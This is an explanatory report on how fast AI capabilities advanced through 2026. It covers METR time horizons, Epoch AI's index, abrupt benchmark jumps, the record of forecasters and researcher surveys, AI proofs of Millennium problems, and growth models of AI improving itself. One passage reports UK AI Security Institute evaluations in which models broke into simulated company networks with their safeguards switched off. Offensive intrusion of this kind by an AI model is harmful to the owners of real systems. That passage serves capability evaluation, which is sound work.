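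The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than that of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Every model faces the same tasks, so if METR has overestimated all human times by half, every horizon is too long by the same proportion and the doubling time is unaffected.

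This protection fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent models would be better than their horizons suggest. The same caution applies to the newest figures, because most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

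A straight line on METR's chart may also hide some acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis from October 2026, finds that getting from three minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The reanalysis used METR's public data, so the difference does not come from a new choice of tasks. If later doublings are harder, a constant doubling time means models are gaining ability faster than before.

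### Epoch's index and the speed-up

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. The index can compare an old model and a new one that never took the same test, because other models have taken both the old model's test and the new one's. The points have no natural unit, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores about 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) about 150.

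Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, though the data from before 2023 are shaky. To test whether the speed-up was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each one predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

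On three of the four measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating.

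Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. This test gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures, where progress did speed up, focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's scale in November 2026. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, and the 20-point gain equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

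### Tests that moved abruptly

Scores on individual tests have risen much less steadily. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like worlds without explaining the rules or the goal, and gives higher scores to models that need fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

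The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Scores then rose very steeply, but in stages. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

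The sharpest change came in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that lets models attack simulated company networks. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through the hardest network. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of those models had broken through it without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models had some advantages, since the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

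Performance on games has followed this pattern too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Most tests count only complete successes. A simple model of failure shows what that does to scores over time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive material does:

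chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose that the horizon h starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Here is what two tests would show, one made of eight-hour tasks and the other of 32-hour tasks:

| Month | Horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks | Score on 32-hour tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 6% | 0% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 25% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% | 6% |
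| 16 | 16 hours | 71% | 25% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 84% | 50% |

The horizon grows at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only the harder test would see almost nothing for eight months and then a rise to 50% within a year.

The formula can also estimate how much underlying progress a jump requires. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. That rise takes about two doublings of the horizon, and thirteen months is more than enough time for them at the recent rate. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 would require nearly four doublings in eight months, about twice the recent rate, although the formula suits this test less well because its score is not a simple success rate.

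But these estimates depend on how steeply success falls with length. Under constant risk, the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found them to be only a sixth to a quarter as long, so METR's curves are flatter than constant risk predicts. On a curve that flat, the rise in the Remote Labor Index would take five or six doublings, and progress on freelance work would have been much faster than the trend. The scores fit either reading, so a threshold can explain a sharp bend in a series but can't rule out an unusual change in the underlying ability.

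The institute's network is an extreme case because the test has only one question. A model that lacks any skill the attack requires will fail in run after run, while one that has them all will probably succeed consistently. Test designers make such patterns more common because they tend to choose problems just beyond what current models can solve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether test scores rise steadily or in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the skill appeared rather suddenly in versions with 13 billion parameters or more.

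A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump came from the scoring. The usual score for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they counted the wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly as models grew. They also found that two strict scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large public collection of tests. Finally, they made an "emergent" ability appear in image networks, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a strict enough score.

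Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, a possibility Wei's group had already mentioned. But a shopkeeper who only wants correct totals would still see a sudden jump in arithmetic ability, even if a researcher tracking individual digits could see it coming. The strength of the gradualness objection therefore depends on which of them has to prepare, and on whether the researcher knows beforehand what to track.

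### Jumps in older technologies

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected historical data on 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It extended each past trend forward and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had delivered at once. If the record height had been rising by one metre a year and a new tower beat it by 150 metres, the tower counted as a jump of 150 years.

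Large jumps are rare, but AI Impacts found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on some measure. They included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and the first nuclear weapons, which had thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. AI Impacts looked for trends in which somebody suspected a jump, so jumps are surely less common among technologies as a whole.

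By this standard, AI has had no comparable jump on METR's scale. If the doubling time is seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. A ten-year jump would take AI, in a single release, from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take about 14 working months.

### What the series leave out

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to each task. When METR tested some repairs from its own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task rated at ten hours based on contractors' times might take an insider between half an hour and two hours.

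Models lag behind on work that depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a rate of progress.

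Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam estimated the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their models' work for their own staff. According to Faisal, Naam found that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold the success rate down even as the models improve. But a factor of 30 or 40 is large, and a good reason not to read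 "a working week" as a week of anyone's actual job.

METR's chart shows only some public models and no unreleased ones. METR did study Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of the evidence METR considered most informative redacted at Anthropic's request.

Average scores also hide unreliable performance on easy questions. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Misreading images caused 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with those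 than with errors on text.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests measure how well a model performs at its best but don't show how badly it performs at its worst. Its worst performance matters most in long jobs. If each of 50 steps has an independent 97% chance of going right and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole job succeeds only 22% of the time.

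## Forecasts and surveys: whether gradual progress was expected

METR's time horizon has grown so regularly that anyone could have extrapolated the trend. The gradualness objection depends on people having done so, and their earlier forecasts show whether they did.

Whether a trend is smooth, whether people predict it, and whether they later find the result ordinary are separate questions. Moore's law was smooth and engineers predicted it, but few of them in 1975 foresaw what people would do with the chips. Text messages surprised the phone companies but were ordinary within a few years.

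### Contests on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting company Hypermind. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test, MATH, consists of competition problems that need a worked-out answer. Another, MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two were about images and video.

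| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought 90% likely to contain the result, but the scores on both MATH and MMLU fell outside them. In 2021 the best system had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was aggressive, but AI nearly reached that score in ten months.

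The forecast of 12.7% was too low only because Google's Minerva, the model that raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high. On this test the forecasters missed a jump, which is more forgivable than missing a smooth curve.

Low pay may not fully explain the forecasters' errors. Their average prize was about $20 per person for each question and year, but Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

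Forecasters who took the earlier miss seriously did better the next time. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt checked his July 2022 predictions for June 2023. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median estimate, while accuracy on MMLU was somewhat above his median. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

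The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger. Its 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI, climate and disease, and superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The AI specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

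One miss on an outcome given a 2% chance proves little, but the participants also underestimated AI on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Across all four questions, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Better language models lay behind all four results, so the mistakes were not independent. Forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated progress. After Minerva, they shortened their estimate for an AI olympiad gold medal from ten years to seven, but it took three.

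The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. So a general habit of expecting technology to progress slowly doesn't explain the errors about AI.

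Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend. Even the participants' pooled forecasts did not beat extending the trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, the result is a problem for the gradualness objection, because steady progress would warn people only if they extended the trend.

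### Forecasters who were nearly right

At the end of 2024, a website called the AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
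| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

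The survey's respondents expected rapid progress, and on software they expected more than occurred. Some had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Their forecasts for hacking were too low, partly because many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a few months old, but that explains only part of the error. Even a threefold rise from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue rose almost fivefold.

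The forecasters were an unusual group. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence is 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Accurate forecasts of one year's test scores do not confirm that date, since Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

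A more conventional panel was too cautious even about the measure with the steadiest trend. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. On April 20, 2026, the best model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

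The forecast can be compared with METR's trend. Between April 20 and the end of the year there are 255 days. In January METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for its usual measure, and if the 80% horizon doubles at the same rate, it would have reached

1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours

by the end of the year. An answer of 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling every 216 days, or about seven months, which is close to METR's original figure from 2025. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their answer is about what somebody would give after learning the trend a year earlier and not looking again.

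The same experts expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% success is about a working week. Earlier models' horizons at 80% success were a sixth to a quarter as long as at 50%. If the same is true of Astra, it has already reached eight hours at 80% success or is very close.

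### Surveys of AI researchers

People who enter forecasting contests may not think like people who build AI. The largest attempt to ask researchers themselves is described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other participants when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

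| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Revisions of this kind roughly measure how much the pace of progress surprised researchers. A researcher who in 2016 expected human-level AI in 2061, and then saw just the progress she expected, should still say 2061 in 2022. The researchers as a group said 2060 in 2022, so those six years had hardly surprised them. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, their forecast had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

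The 2023 round included people from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those of the original two groups. News coverage may have changed people's opinions as much as the technology did. Either way, researchers had not accounted for that year's events in their earlier forecasts.

The gap between the two columns is much larger than the revision and makes little sense, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. They also found that people give later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year at a fixed probability. In 2023, answers to the first wording put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, and answers to the second put it 17 years away. That 17-year difference is a good reason not to take 2047 literally. But every round used both wordings, so wording does not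 explain the shift between rounds.

The forecasts for particular tasks moved in both directions. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, which suggests that researchers in 2016 had been too optimistic about many of them. In 2022, respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the researchers' median estimate of the chance that a machine could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%.

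Most of the researchers also expected progress beyond human level to be gradual. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level machines, and a 60% chance within 30 years. But when Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked whether it was broadly correct, the median answer was a 50% chance.

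According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to its 2023 survey and 15% took part, a respectable rate for a survey of specialists. People who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner and were somewhat less likely to respond, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

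Dates around the middle of the century have long been popular. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a poll of 35 participants at a 2011 conference, whose median date for human-level machines was 2050. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel also said 2050. LEAP used a demanding standard, which required a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The date was also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system existed, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Even so, it is odd that the usual guess did not change after 15 years of progress.

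Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted LEAP's experts with the leaders of AI companies, citing what looked like a low probability of rapid progress by 2030. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, and their average answer was 23%. This is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report after readers complained.

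### Vinge, Kurzweil and dates that came too soon

Forecasts about AI were too optimistic for much of its history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took 39 years, and the theorem took longer. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century did not arrive. In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of that year, models still failed at many tasks that ordinary employees do.

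Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. Machines now beat the best people at some kinds of mathematics but remain worse than ordinary employees at other things, so nothing yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Vinge was right that it would not come before 2005, but that was the easier half of his prediction. A 25-year window without probabilities also leaves a forecaster a lot of room to be right.

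Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are more precise and have not yet arrived. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by 2029, with interviews lasting two hours instead of a few minutes. Whether or not he wins, 2029 looks far less eccentric now than it did then. As recently as 2022, the researchers' date for machines doing every task was 31 years later than his.

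If human-level AI arrives by the early 2030s, two people who relied heavily on hardware trends will have made better predictions than surveys of the people building AI. That would be evidence in favour of extending trends, but weaker evidence than it seems, because many enthusiasts have predicted dates and people mostly remember the ones that still look good.

### The mathematics of 2026

Forecasters did especially badly on the mathematics results of 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved only one in the next 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by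 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

The first success came within about a year, in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

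Some of the low answers reflected the prize's rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays, and many pessimists argued that this nearly ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. Others doubted the technology, and one expert wrote that the current generation of AI could not do this sort of creative mathematical work at all. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and its collaborators were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Pessimists tended to ignore or dismiss such statements from companies. A rival of Google DeepMind solved the problem twenty months after Hassabis's statement.

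The experts disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes the same wide disagreement about 2040, for which the upper quarter gave 81% or more and the lower quarter 30% or less.

Open forecasting sites were similarly divided:

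- On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. They were predicting a published solution by an AI working alone, so Alpöge's proof would not count.
- A play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, stood at 31%.
- A much smaller one, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% to the years from 2025 to 2029.

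So some people did see it coming, at least within a few years.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 a month earlier. In July the Metaculus estimate had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. He also quotes an answer in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

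These forecasts failed despite a growing number of warning signs. AI had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in 2025, and OpenAI had released hundreds of results on October 6, 2026. Alpöge's timeline starts with one of those results and ends with the finished proof on November 16, less than six weeks later. Mathematicians could follow much of AI's progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, but most still expected a proof to be many years away.

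### When surprise fades

People can also be astonished by something and then get used to it. Computer scientists call one version of this the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Larry Tesler, who worked on early personal computers, said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess is the usual example. Many people thought playing it well required real thought until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and afterwards they said Deep Blue was only calculating.

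The evidence for the AI effect is mostly anecdotes like this one. Sometimes people are also right to change their minds, because the way a machine does a task may show that it takes less intelligence than they had thought. Deep Blue, for example, could do little besides play chess. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came close to measuring the effect in 2023, when they found that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. This shows that people's criteria can change, but the study looked at criteria for being human rather than for intelligence, and over minutes rather than years. Nobody seems to have asked the same people, before and after a machine learned to do something, whether doing it takes intelligence.

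The Riemann hypothesis would be a good case for such a study, because some people said beforehand what a proof by AI would mean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Two days after the announcement, Häggström responded to the suggestion that the problem might have been easier than everyone thought. He quotes Nate Soares, a writer on the dangers of AI, who granted the point but added that much better methods for AI might then also be easier to find than expected. For now, few mathematicians treat the proof as ordinary. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

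People can also become less surprised by AI because they have come to expect more from it. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the proof, the probability bettors gave to someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which he thought was an overreaction. A solution in 2027 would now surprise these bettors much less than it would have in early November, but they would think no less of the achievement. Someone who is no longer surprised by AI may be less impressed by it or may expect more from it, and these call for different responses.

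Opinion polls rarely separate them. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety also rose. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, so familiarity has not made people calm. Yet hardly any Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem, and the AI Digest's forecasters had expected more than three times as many to do so.

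The public also expects less of AI than experts do. LEAP asks its panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. These increases are small given how much AI improved in those nine months, though the survey ended before the mathematics results of the autumn.

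No study appears to follow how people get used to AI as it improves, but research on how they get used to a warming climate offers an analogy. In a 2019 study, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that people soon stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on only the previous two to eight years. In experiments published in 2025, Grace Liu and colleagues showed some people a graph of a town's slowly rising winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake froze each year. The underlying trends were equivalent, but people who saw the lake record judged the effect of climate change to be greater, because they perceived a sudden shift. METR's chart is more like the temperature graph because it shows gradual change, while the Riemann hypothesis is more like the lake record because it is either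 solved or not. The analogy is loose, since AI changes much faster than the climate and many people use it every day.

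## AI doing AI research: growth models and measurements inside AI companies

A trend is useful as a warning only while it continues, and people did nearly all the research behind the trend in METR's chart. When AI does some of that research, each improvement in AI also makes AI a better researcher. Sotala and Walsh had to make up numbers for what happens next. Growth models can at least show what the outcome depends on, and AI companies have begun to publish measurements.

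### A model of the feedback loop

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort / difficulty

Nick Bostrom used "optimization power" for the amount of design work that goes into improving an AI, weighted by its quality. He used "recalcitrance" for how much of that work it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. AI that designs AI increases optimization power, but recalcitrance probably rises too, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

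Economists use a more exact version for research of all kinds:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. R is the research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

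While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. R then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1.

To see how much r matters, set β to 1, so that r equals λ. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time, and the times add up to a finite total:

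1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … ≈ 7.7

If the first doubling takes six months, the software becomes infinitely good in just under four years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The software never stops improving, but it never runs away either. These are the times needed for a given improvement, counted in first doubling times:

| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
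|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4× | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 32× | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1,024× | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| about 1,000,000× | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |

The columns are almost the same in the top rows but differ enormously by the bottom. After only the first two doublings, an observer would need to measure software progress to within a few per cent to tell runaway growth from growth that fizzles out, and the best current estimates disagree by far more than that. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

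No real quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve of this kind to the world's population, and their curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion, because people started having fewer children. Software must also have a limit, the best possible program for a given set of chips, and r falls towards zero as programmers approach it. A runaway would therefore bend into an S-shape. The height of the bend matters because software that stops improving after ten doublings is still about a thousand times better than when it started.

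### Why the loop might fizzle

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest sceptical argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might come close to human intelligence, but disputes the assumption about growth. In one version of Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such a claim needs very strong evidence. Evidence of fast growth now isn't enough, because the growth also has to last through many rounds of self-improvement.

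Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, which leaves the harder ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

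A single bottleneck could also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits chips, because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

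Thorstad's last reason, which resembles Vinge's joke about logarithms, is that exponential growth in computing has brought at best steady, linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain what that means.

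Ramez Naam made a shorter case in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposed that designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, and the successor could manage only another 19%. Each gain is the square root of the one before:

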